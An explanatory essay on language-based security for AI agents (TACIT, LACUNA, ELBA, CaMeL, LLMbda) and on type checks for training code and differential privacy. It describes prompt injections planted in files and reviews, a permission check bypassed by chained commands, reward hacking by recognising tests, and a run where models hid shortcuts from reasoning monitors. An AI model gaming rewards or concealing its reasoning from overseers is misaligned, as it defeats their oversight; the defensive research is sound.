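A budget limits how much an agent can spend, and an approval covers a single payment, but neither controls where the agent sends what it has read. Suppose an agent may read the files in a project and call the cloud service that runs its language model. If one of the files contains a password, the agent can read it and send it to the cloud service in its next call. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can use, would not prevent this leak, because it allows both steps.

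Another common defence checks an agent's commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but it can miss a command written in an unexpected way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) cites a March 2026 fault in the coding agent Claude Code. When the agent joined several commands into one line, the permission system checked only the first against its list.

Several research systems from 2026 instead require the agent to write its next action as a program, and type-check that program before running it:

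1. A developer writes a typed function for each tool and decides which permissions the agent's code can refer to.
2. The model receives the task and the signatures of those functions, and writes a short program.
3. The compiler checks the program. If it finds an error, nothing runs, and the model receives the error message and tries again, as in ordinary coding.
4. If the compiler accepts the program, it runs. The model receives whatever results the developer's rules let it see, and may write another program.

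An injected instruction can change what the model tries to do, but the resulting code still has to pass the type checker.

### Capabilities, pure functions and information flow

A capability is an unforgeable value that gives any code holding it permission to use a resource. A file handle is a capability if code can reach the file only through that handle, and the `Budget` type works the same way for money. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966. Some operating systems use them, but most programming languages don't. In Python, for example, any function can open a file or a network connection.

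A pure function only computes a result from its inputs. It doesn't write to files, send messages or change variables outside itself. It can safely process a password because it can pass information on only through its result.

Information flows from one part of a program to another if a change in the first can change the second. Information-flow control restricts these flows. It can protect confidentiality by preventing secrets from influencing anything outsiders can see, and integrity by preventing untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions, such as choosing who receives a payment. Prompt injection is an attack on integrity, though attackers often use it to steal secrets.

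### How TACIT tracks permissions

Odersky and colleagues built TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types) on Scala 3, a language that Odersky designed. An experimental part of the Scala compiler, the capture checker, records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use. This list is the value's capture set. For functions, it appears next to the arrow:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | a pure function from text to a number |
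| `String ->{log} Unit` | a function that takes text, returns nothing useful and may use `log` |
| `String => Unit` | the same, but it may use any capability |

The compiler works out the capture set from the function's body. If `log` is a file capability, the function `line => log.write(line)` has the second type. Like the borrow checker, this check is conservative. A capture set contains everything the function might use, so it includes `log` even if the call to `log.write` is in a branch that never runs. The compiler accepts a pure function wherever an impure one is allowed, but rejects an impure function where a pure one is required.

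Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. In TACIT, code that needs files asks for a folder and receives a file-system capability, here called `fs`, for the length of one block:

```scala
val reader = requestFileSystem("/reports") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("may.txt").read()   // error: fs would leave the block
}
reader()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file later, after the permission has ended. That function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, but `fs` exists only inside the block. No type outside the block can mention `fs`, so the compiler rejects the program. For a similar reason, Rust's compiler rejects a function that returns a reference to its own local variable. A capture set prevents a value from outlasting a permission, much as a Rust lifetime prevents a reference from outlasting the memory it refers to.

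The compiler can't always tell which file the agent will ask for, since a program may compute the path as it runs. TACIT therefore checks at runtime that every path lies inside the requested folder, and that network addresses and external commands are on lists of permitted names.

### Secrets that only pure functions can process

When an agent's program reads a file from a protected folder, TACIT returns the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`:

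```scala
val key: Classified[String] = readClassified("key.txt")
val size = key.map(k => k.length)              // accepted
val copy = key.map(k => { log.write(k); k })   // rejected: uses log
```

The `map` method applies a function to the contents and wraps the result again, so `size` is a `Classified[Int]`. Its signature accepts only pure functions. The function in the last line has `log` in its capture set, so the compiler rejects it. Taking the contents out of the wrapper requires a separate capability, which the agent doesn't have. Printing a classified value shows the contents to the user but returns only `Classified(****)` to the model.

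Odersky and colleagues illustrate the method with a set of confidential contracts. A user wants a summary of what has changed between versions. The contracts must not reach the cloud model that runs the agent, and nothing written in them may steer the agent. The developer gives the agent's code read access to the document database and write access to one output file. The code can also call `diff`, which compares two texts, and `summarize`, which sends a text to a separate language model that has no tools and no memory of earlier requests. With some names simplified, the agent could write:

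```scala
val before  = docs.read("lease-2025")              // Classified[Text]
val after   = docs.read("lease-2026")              // Classified[Text]
val both    = before.aggregate(after)              // a classified pair
val changes = both.map((a, b) => diff(a, b))       // Classified[Text]
val summary = changes.map(text => summarize(text)) // Classified[Text]
out.writeClassified(summary)
```

The cloud model writes this program without seeing either contract. If it added a line that sent `changes` to a website, the compiler would reject the program, because the code has no network capability and can't unwrap the text. An instruction hidden in a contract would reach only the summarising model. It could distort the summary but couldn't cause any other action, because that model has no tools.

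The compiler treats `summarize` as pure even though it sends text to another model. The compiler can confirm that the function doesn't use any of the agent's capabilities, but it can't confirm whether the service behind the function retains data from each request. A person has to make sure the signature is correct, as with a Rust wrapper around a C library.

### TACIT's trusted base

Scala, like Rust, has features that bypass its checks. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in safe mode, a restricted form of the language that bans unchecked type conversions and reflection (looking up parts of the program by name as it runs). Safe mode also limits which libraries the code can call. Library authors can mark a module as safe by hand, much as Rust programmers put unsafe code behind a safe function. They could do this for a cache that stores the results of a pure function, because it changes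 a variable without affecting its callers.

Exceptions, the signals a program raises when something goes wrong, could leak a secret through an error message. Safe mode can't ban them because even dividing by zero raises one. Instead, TACIT catches them at runtime and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap.

The trusted base includes the compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, any model that processes secrets, and a reusable library of about 1,000 lines. Researchers have proved that the basic rules of capture checking are sound and checked the proofs by machine, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides everything TACIT needs. As in Rust, a compiler bug could let a harmful program through.

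### Leak tests and ordinary tasks

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a small software project with a folder of access keys and confidential documents. They paired 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 planted injections. They also wrote 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets outright or pretended to be entitled to them. Each model attempted all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the `Classified` wrapper and once with them as plain text. The table shows the number of trials in which the agent's output contained no secrets.

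| Model | Kind of trial | Wrapper | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request for secrets | 11 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Injection | 120 of 120 | 117 of 120 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Request for secrets | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

With the wrapper, 100% of trials were free of leaks for both models, compared with 98.5% for Sonnet and 91.6% for MiniMax without it. If the compiler and library work as designed, the wrapper should prevent leaks with any model, so the trials mainly test for faults in the implementation. They are weaker evidence of how the wrapper would hold up against an attacker who deliberately searches for bugs in the compiler.

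The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without it, and MiniMax completed 90.0% with it and 88.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet did worse without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also compared TACIT with standard tool calls on tasks without attacks. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five issues. At most 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests needed a retry because they didn't compile. The τ²-bench comparison doesn't isolate the effect of type checking, because TACIT also let the models combine several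 tool calls in one program.

Finally, they ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injections in banking, office work, the messaging service Slack and travel. Only one of 1,926 injections counted as successful. In that case, a user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer. AgentDojo counted this as a success because the answer contained the other hotel's name. TACIT's policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so the agent broke no rule.

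### All-or-nothing actions in LACUNA

In TACIT, the program that runs the agent is separate from the programs the model writes. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by largely the same team, describes a system of the same name that combines them. A developer writes an ordinary Scala program and inserts a call such as `agent[Int]("...")` wherever it needs the model. The quoted text is the task, and `Int` is the type of result the program needs. When execution reaches the call, the model writes code for the task. The compiler then checks the code as if the developer had typed it there.

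Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that holds a balance of 100 and asks the model to subtract 50 and return what is left. The model writes:

```scala
balance -= 50
s"$balance left"     // error: text, but the call needs a number
```

The compiler rejects both lines together, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. In Python, the subtraction would take effect before the mistake caused an error, and a second attempt could subtract another 50. The guarantee covers only rejected code. An accepted program can still stop after some of its actions have taken effect, for instance if a tool fails.

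The model's code can use only the names visible where the developer placed the call, so the placement determines what the code is allowed to do. If a block provides network access, code inside the block can use the network, but code after it can't. The model's code may contain further `agent` calls under the same rules. A program can also place an `agent` call inside the pure function it passes to `map`. A trusted local model called there can read the secret before writing code, but the compiler still rejects any code that isn't pure.

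LACUNA demands more of the model than separate tool calls do. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% in LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. That 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The compiler rejected 22% of the programs that DeepSeek wrote for the retail tasks, and 89% of those that the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for the telecom tasks.

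On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 injections succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues note that the type checker can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task requires. It also can't detect whether a developer has granted more permissions than the task needs.

### ELBA and language-based agent control

Zhou and colleagues built their system, ELBA, on Haskell, in which the type of a computation shows whether it can have side effects. An expression of type `Int` only computes a number, while one of type `IO Int` may also read files or use the network. If a developer asks ELBA's agent for an `Int`, the type checker rejects any program that tries to delete a file. Haskell has a few functions that bypass this rule, but its restricted form, Safe Haskell, excludes them.

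Developers can define their own effect types, which permit less than `IO`. In one example, an agent collects references for a bibliography, and every entry it saves must come from DBLP, a database of computer-science publications. The effect type permits only searching DBLP, fetching an entry and saving an entry. Fetching returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and saving accepts only values of that type. Code outside the library can't create one, just as it couldn't create an `Approved` payment. The agent can still sort and filter entries with any pure code.

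Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA on 100 topics with an ordinary agent that had a web-search tool. None of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), while 19 of the ordinary agent's 1,002 did.

They call the general approach language-based agent control. Suppose a language guarantees some property for every program that passes its type checker. They prove that the guarantee also holds for programs that call agents, as long as every program an agent writes passes the type checker before it runs. The proof replaces each agent call with an ordinary function that gets code from a model, type-checks it and runs it. This function itself has a valid type, so the whole system is a program that the guarantee already covers.

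### Labels that ELBA checks at runtime

For information-flow control, ELBA relies on LIO, a Haskell library that does much of its checking at runtime. Each computation has a label, which records the sources that have influenced it and who may see its data. When the computation reads a web page, LIO adds that site to the label. If the computation then tries to write somewhere that doesn't accept data influenced by the site, LIO stops it with an error.

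ELBA's type checker ensures that the agent's program can't avoid these runtime checks, because the program's type permits only LIO's operations for reading and writing. The type checker doesn't guarantee that the program will pass them, so LIO may stop the program after some of its actions have taken effect, which can't happen when a compiler rejects a program.

An agent that read many untrusted pages would soon lose most of its permissions. It can avoid this by delegating the reading to a sub-agent, which returns its result in a sealed wrapper that has its own label. The main agent can pass the wrapper, without opening it, to a tool that sends messages, and the tool checks the label. The sub-agent can also use tools, but only those its own label still allows.

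Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and injection even with the policies off, so the ordinary benchmark couldn't show whether the policies helped. The researchers therefore simulated a worst-case injection. Whenever a sub-agent read an injected text, ELBA replaced all its instructions with the attacker's text. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model, for a total of 735 trials per model.

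| Model | Injections resisted, policies off | Injections resisted, policies on | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

Between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded with the policies off, depending on the model, and none succeeded with them on. AgentDojo had scored 29 of the runs with policies as successful attacks because the agent opened a particular web address, but Zhou and colleagues checked all 29 and found that none broke the policy.

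The policies also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Some of that loss is hard to avoid, because a policy that prevents web pages from directing an agent will also block a user's request to follow the instructions on a page. Zhou and colleagues see a use for such strict policies where a person can review the blocked actions, since the agent can then take the allowed actions without approval.

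### CaMeL and the gaps in runtime tracking

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks data entirely at runtime. It builds on a two-model pattern that Willison described in 2023. One language model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and the other reads untrusted data but has no tools.

CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program in a subset of Python before the agent reads anything. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. If the program takes an address from an email and tries to send a document there, the interpreter can trace the address to the email, and the policy can block the action.

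An injected instruction arrives too late to change a program the model has already written. But the agent also can't revise its plan in response to what it finds, whereas agents in TACIT and ELBA can write a new program after each result. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks without attacks. With policies on, it completed 4 to 6, depending on the model, and ELBA completed 8 to 10. With policies off, the two systems did about equally well. ELBA took roughly three times as long because it calls the model more often.

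TACIT's results against CaMeL are mixed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of AgentDojo's travel tasks and CaMeL completed 1%. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL completed 81%.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including a kind of leak that researchers have known about since the 1970s. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a secret value is true. If the secret is false, the variable keeps its old value, which also reveals the secret. CaMeL's interpreter follows only the branch that runs, so it marks the variable as secret when the program changes it but not when the program skips the change. A static checker covers both branches. In TACIT, only a pure function can examine the secret, and such a function can't change an outside variable in either branch.

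Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL's retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks the data. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret piece by piece.

### A machine-checked theorem for runtime labels

Garby and colleagues show that a system with runtime labels can have a security proof too. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language without static types. Its programs can send prompts to a language model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation. To prevent the leak through a skipped branch, the interpreter stops any program that tries to add to a public conversation after branching on a secret.

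Their main theorem is a form of noninterference. Roughly, if two runs start from inputs that differ only in their secrets, the public results don't reveal which run is which. Language models choose tokens at random, so the theorem compares the probabilities of the public results instead of individual results. It also has to allow for runs that never finish or that the interpreter stops, since whether a run finishes may depend on a secret. Let p be the probability that the program fails to finish with one secret, and q the probability with another. Garby and colleagues show that

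½ Σ |P(r) − Q(r)| ≤ (p + q) / 2

The sum is over every public result r, and P(r) and Q(r) are the probabilities of r with the first and second secret. If the program always finishes, the right side is zero, so each public result has the same probability with either secret.

The proof was checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The interpreter is also written in Lean and proved to match the definitions in the theorem, so the proof covers the program that runs the agent, not just a simplified model of it. The proof still assumes that the code that contacts the language model works correctly and that developers have labelled their data sources correctly.

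Labels this strict would make some useful tasks impossible, so LLMbda has an operation called `endorse`, which marks untrusted data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets, but endorsing may still let untrusted data influence an action.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, it completed 36 of 48 runs, compared with 18 of 48 for CaMeL with its policies on. They found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and injection, a program written for the user's task would never make the tool call the attacker needs. Planning in advance defeats those attacks without any labels, so a high score on AgentDojo is weaker evidence for information-flow control than it may appear.

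### Harmful actions that pass the checks

Two of the 1,296 injections that Garby and colleagues tried against their agent succeeded. In both cases, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents to complete the task. Labels can record that payment details came from a file, but not whether the request in the file is legitimate. Switching off endorsement blocks the attack but also blocks the genuine payment.

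An agent can also make mistakes that the type checker permits, even with no attacker involved. In the airline tasks that Odersky and colleagues used to test TACIT, the function that cancels a reservation takes the reservation number as text. All reservation numbers have the same type, so the compiler accepts the wrong one too. A series of permitted steps can also do harm that no single step would.

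A program's timing can also reveal secrets. A pure function can take longer for some passwords than for others, so anyone who measures the delay learns something about the password. TACIT doesn't prevent this. The theorem about LLMbda doesn't rule out leaks through timing either, or through whether a program finishes.

TACIT controls which external commands an agent may start, but not what those programs do, because they run outside the language that the compiler checked. Even a command that looks harmless can be a problem, since many build tools run code from the project they build. An agent that can edit the project and start the build tool can therefore run code that no one has type-checked. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox for external commands where security is critical.

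The policy itself may be wrong. TACIT wraps files in folders someone has marked as protected, so if an employee saves a confidential contract in an ordinary folder, the agent's program receives it as plain text. The compiler will then accept a program that prints the contract into the cloud model's conversation.

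## What can be checked in the code that trains a network

The code that trains a network is an ordinary program, so a compiler can check it. Most of it is written in Python, where many mistakes show up only after the code has run for hours on expensive hardware. Other mistakes never show up, because a faulty training run still produces weights.

### Array shapes

An array's shape is the list of its dimensions. In the layer Wx + b, a table W with 4 rows and 3 columns needs an x with 3 entries. PyTorch, a widely used Python library for training networks, stops with an error if x has 4. But some mismatches cause no error:

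```python
error = predictions - labels    # shapes (100,) and (100, 1)
loss = (error ** 2).mean()      # averages 10,000 numbers instead of 100
```

Here `predictions` is a plain list of 100 numbers and `labels` is a column of 100. The library stretches both into a 100-by-100 table and compares every prediction with every label. The loss is then lowest when the network predicts the average label for every example, and the network trains smoothly towards that useless answer.

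In Dex, a research language from Google, an array's type includes the set of values its index can take. A program subtracts two arrays by naming an index and subtracting the entries at that index. An entry of `labels` would be a one-element array instead of a number, so the compiler would reject the subtraction.

Checking PyTorch code is harder because it has no such types. PyTea, a static analyser, collects the conditions that shapes must meet along each path through a program and uses a solver to look for violations. It can catch the wrong x, but PyTorch allows the subtraction above, so catching that mistake would require the programmer to state what they intended. The jaxtyping library lets programmers put intended shapes in function signatures and normally checks them at runtime.

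### Random keys and memory buffers

Training uses random numbers to set the first weights and to shuffle the data. In JAX, another Python library for training networks, each function that produces random numbers takes a key, and the same key always gives the same numbers:

```python
key = jax.random.key(0)
a = jax.random.normal(key, (3,))
b = jax.random.normal(key, (3,))   # the same three numbers as a
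```

The programmer should have split the key into two new ones, much as a parent agent splits a `Budget`. JAX has an experimental checker, off by default, that reports an error when a program uses a key twice. Its rule is close to an affine type's. The checker can find the mistake before a function runs if JAX compiles that function, and otherwise it works at runtime. A programmer who wants the same numbers twice can clone the key.

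Memory buffers need a similar rule. Each training step replaces the old weights with new ones, and keeping both can take twice the memory. JAX therefore lets a program donate the old array's memory to the new one. If the program later reads the old array, JAX reports an error at runtime. In Rust, the donation would be a move:

```rust
let new_weights = step(weights, &gradient);
save(&weights);                // error E0382: weights has moved
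```

### Race-free GPU code

Training runs mostly on GPUs, which execute thousands of threads at once. A function that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. Suppose a kernel reverses an array of four numbers in place, with one thread for each position. Thread 0 copies position 3 to position 0, while thread 3 copies position 0 to position 3. If thread 0 writes before thread 3 reads, thread 3 copies back the value thread 0 just wrote, and the original first number is lost.

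Descend, a research language modelled on Rust, extends borrow checking to this case. Its compiler tracks which threads can access which parts of an array. It rejects the reversal because one thread reads a position that another writes, with no synchronisation step in between.

*Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and Gelado, 2026) brings such checks to Rust itself. It presents NVIDIA's cuTile Rust, which splits an output array into pieces that don't overlap and gives each part of the kernel exclusive access to its own piece. The paper proves that kernels written in cuTile Rust's safe subset have no data races. This safety had little effect on speed in a test on one of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, where cuTile Rust multiplied matrices at 98% of the speed of cuBLAS, the company's own optimised library.

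cuTile Rust is tied to NVIDIA's hardware. Drehwald, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Offload in Rust*, add GPU support for several manufacturers to the Rust compiler itself. Their compiler also uses ownership for speed. Because an exclusive reference guarantees that nothing else can change an array, the compiler can plan more efficiently when to copy it to or from the GPU.

### Test data that leaks into training

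Developers test a network on examples they kept out of training. The test is misleading if information from those examples has already reached the network, as in this program:

```python
scaled = StandardScaler().fit_transform(data)
train, test = train_test_split(scaled)
```

The first line rescales the data using the mean and spread of all the rows, including those that the second line sets aside for testing. The program should split the data first and compute the mean and spread from the training rows alone. A static analyser can find this mistake by following the data through the program, much as information-flow control follows a secret. LeakageDetector, a 2025 plug-in for the code editor PyCharm, does this for several common patterns.

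Such tools analyze only the program, so they cannot detect when the same document appears in both the training file and the test file. This matters for language models in particular, because they train on web pages, some of which contain copies of test questions.

### Differential privacy and sensitivity

The checks described so far catch mistakes in how training code handles its data. Type systems for differential privacy establish a property of the trained network itself.

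A trained network can reveal details of the data it learned from. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Toro, Darais and colleagues (2020), in *Contextual Linear Types for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

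Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10%, plus the small allowance δ. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that record was in the data.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise, and the amount depends on sensitivity. A function f on numbers is c-sensitive if, for all x and y,

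|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · |x − y|

Doubling a number is 2-sensitive, while squaring has no finite sensitivity. For datasets, the distance between two inputs is the number of records in which they differ. Reed and Pierce's *Distance Makes the Types Grow Stronger* gives the example of a hospital that publishes how many of its patients are over 40. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. Adding a little noise to the count therefore hides any individual while keeping the total useful.

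The number of patients over 40 who are called John Doe also has a sensitivity of 1. It gets the same noise, which hides an answer that can only be about 0 or 1. Multiplying the answer by 1,000 doesn't help, because that raises the sensitivity to 1,000 and the noise along with it.

### How a type records sensitivity

Reed and Pierce built this idea into Fuzz, a language they introduced in 2010. The type checker labels each input with a bound on how sensitive the result is to it, which it finds largely by counting how many times the program uses the input. The expression `x + 1` uses `x` once and is 1-sensitive, while `x + x` is 2-sensitive. If a program passes the result of a 2-sensitive function to a 3-sensitive one, the combination is 6-sensitive.

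An affine type lets a value be used at most once, and Fuzz generalises this to a limit of any size. Fuzz can overestimate sensitivity. For example, it treats `x - x` as 2-sensitive because `x` appears twice, even though the result is always zero.

Fuzz handles only the strictest form of differential privacy, with δ = 0. *Duet* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to (ε, δ)-differential privacy and to machine learning. In Duet, a programmer who adds noise states the maximum sensitivity the noise is meant to cover. If the stated maximum is 1 and the expression is `x + x`, the program doesn't type-check.

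### Clipped gradients in numbers

Gradient descent moves the weights according to a gradient, the list of slopes ∂L/∂w for all the weights. A neural network's gradient has no fixed bound, so one unusual example could change it by any amount. Private training therefore computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that is longer than a chosen limit C. This is called clipping. Here it is for a network with two weights, two people's records and C = 2:

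| | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (3, 4) | 5 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 |
| Bob | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| Sum | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 | (1.8, 2.4) | 3 |

Removing Ann's record moves the clipped sum by a distance of 2. No record of any kind can move it further, so the sum has sensitivity C. The training program then adds a random number to each entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation

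s = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁸, this gives s ≈ 1,221, which would make the sum for Ann and Bob useless. But with 100,000 examples, the program divides the noisy sum by 100,000, leaving noise of about 0.012 per weight. Across 4,192 weights, as in Karpathy's small model, the noise would typically have a total length of about 0.8, compared with at most 2 for the average clipped gradient. The network can still learn because the noise partly cancels out over many steps.

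Each step uses the same data again, so the privacy losses accumulate. Simple addition over 1,000 steps gives ε = 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. A better theorem, known as advanced composition, gives

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′))

for k steps, where δ′ is a further small allowance for failure. With k = 1,000 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the total is about 1.6, or a factor of about 5. Duet's type checker applies this theorem to the training loop. The bound it derives for noisy gradient descent matches one that experts had proved by hand.

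Suppose a programmer clips to 2 but calculates the noise for C = 1. Each step then gets half the noise it needs. Abuah (2026) points out in *Forte* that such an error has no visible symptom, because the program runs and its output looks plausible. Duet would reject the program because the stated sensitivity is too low.

### Why the guarantee covers any weights

The initial weights don't depend on the data, and later weights depend on it only through the noisy sums. Clipping limits each record's contribution to C whatever the current weights are, so checking the code doesn't require predicting what the network will learn.

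The rest follows from a property called post-processing. Any calculation on a differentially private result is also private, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. This covers computing the weights from the noisy sums and anything anyone later does with the finished network, including attempts to extract training records.

The guarantee therefore applies to the training procedure, and nobody can confirm it by inspecting the finished weights, because a training program that added no noise could, in principle, have produced the same weights.

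Companies use this kind of training. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) mentions Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, and an open-source implementation from Meta.

### What privacy types leave out

Differential privacy only limits the influence of single records, so a differentially private network can still be inaccurate, biased or easy to misuse. It can also reveal facts that many records share. If a company's emails repeat the same password a hundred times, the guarantee for a single email does little to protect the password, because the bound weakens as the number of emails containing it grows. Toro and colleagues state that when δ = 0, ε for a group of k records is k times as large as for one record.

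The guarantee also depends on assumptions that Duet's type checker does not verify, including that the noise generator is correct. *Fuzzi* (2019), which describes a related language, warns that its proofs are about real numbers, while the running program uses floating-point numbers, which computers round. A program's running time can also reveal something about the data. If a program used the same random key for two steps, anyone who saw both noisy sums could subtract one from the other and cancel the noise.

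The theorems behind the types must also be correct. Toro and colleagues note that experts have published several incorrect versions of one well-known private algorithm in peer-reviewed papers. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* offers a corrected analysis of the standard method for training networks privately.

### Sensitivity types in Rust

For years these type systems existed mainly in research languages. *Solo* (2021) explains that no one had implemented the approaches based on linear types in a mainstream language, because they needed a host language that supported such types. Solo tracks sensitivity with Haskell's ordinary types instead. Abuah's Forte tracks it in Rust, where programs often change values in place. A function might borrow a running total and add one person's contribution to it, which changes the total's sensitivity partway through the program.

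Forte can track such changes because of exclusive borrows. Suppose a function takes two exclusive references, doubles the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If both references pointed to the same total, Forte would record the old sensitivity for a value that had just doubled, and the program would add too little noise. Rust's borrow checker rejects that call before Forte's check begins, because two exclusive references can't point to the same value at once. It rejects `swap(&mut x, &mut x)` for the same reason.

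Abuah tested Forte on re-implementations of code from OpenDP, an open-source library for private statistics. OpenDP contains 68 formulas for the sensitivity of operations, which it uses without checking. Only 14 have a written proof. One of the others covers a sum of numbers that the program has first forced into a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 100, replacing one record can change the sum by up to 100. Forte derives that figure and rejects a program where the sensitivity is given as 1. It also rejects a sum of numbers without a fixed range.

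Forte assumes a programmer who makes honest mistakes, and leaves the noise itself and rounding errors outside its guarantee.

### Training errors that pass every check

In gradient descent, a program subtracts the gradient, scaled by the step size, from the weights. If the programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, every shape and type stays the same. For a single weight w with the loss L = (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the correct update gives w = 0.6 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. The wrong update gives w = −0.6 and raises the loss to 12.96.

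That mistake is easy to spot because the loss climbs. In 2019, OpenAI researchers described a worse one, made while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of both the ratings and a term that kept the text natural. While the team slept, the model kept writing fluent text but learned to produce what people had rated lowest, which was sexually explicit material.

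Type checking doesn't catch wrong labels either. If 0 should mean cat and 1 should mean dog, but the labels in a set of animal photos are reversed, the network learns to classify cats as dogs and vice versa. Both labels are valid integers, and the loss falls as it would with correct labels.

A badly chosen reward is harder to notice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the reward for writing code is the share of tests that the code passes, a model can get the maximum reward by writing code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, define reward hacking as exploiting a misspecified objective to get a high reward without achieving the intended goal. The reward in this example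 still has the correct type, a number, and is calculated exactly as the programmer specified.

A standard term in a training objective can have side effects that no type describes. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments with open models that learned to hack their rewards. The researchers added a KL penalty, which keeps a model's output close to that of the model it started from. The models still hacked their rewards, but their written reasoning now described genuine attempts to solve the problem.

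### Training pressure on a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. If training penalises shortcuts and the penalty also covers this reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned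 shortcuts became about four times as common. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

A programmer could expose the reasoning to a penalty by mistake. Could separate types for reasoning and answers prevent that? What follows is analysis, since it describes a design that Google is not known to have tried. In Rust, the design might look like this:

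```rust
pub struct Reasoning { text: String }
pub struct Answer { text: String }

fn shortcut_penalty(answer: &Answer) -> f64 { /* ... */ }

let (reasoning, answer) = split_output(output);
let p = shortcut_penalty(&reasoning);   // error E0308: mismatched types
```

If the mistake is passing the wrong text to the penalty, the compiler catches it before training begins. It doesn't catch a penalty written to take the model's whole output, because that program's types are consistent. The labels also depend on `split_output`, which finds the end of the reasoning at runtime. If it cuts too early, some reasoning gets the type `Answer`.

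Developers also need monitoring programs that read the reasoning. Such a program might return a suspicion score, and a later edit to the code could subtract that score from the reward. The two types above would not prevent this, because the score is an ordinary number. A stricter design would wrap everything computed from the reasoning, as TACIT wraps secrets in `Classified`, and let the training code accept only rewards without that wrapper.

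Even with perfect separation in the code, a penalty on answers alone could change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. In a comparable run in Google's report, where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout training. Hiding the reasoning was enough to prevent the decline in that run, at least, but only the experiment could show this.

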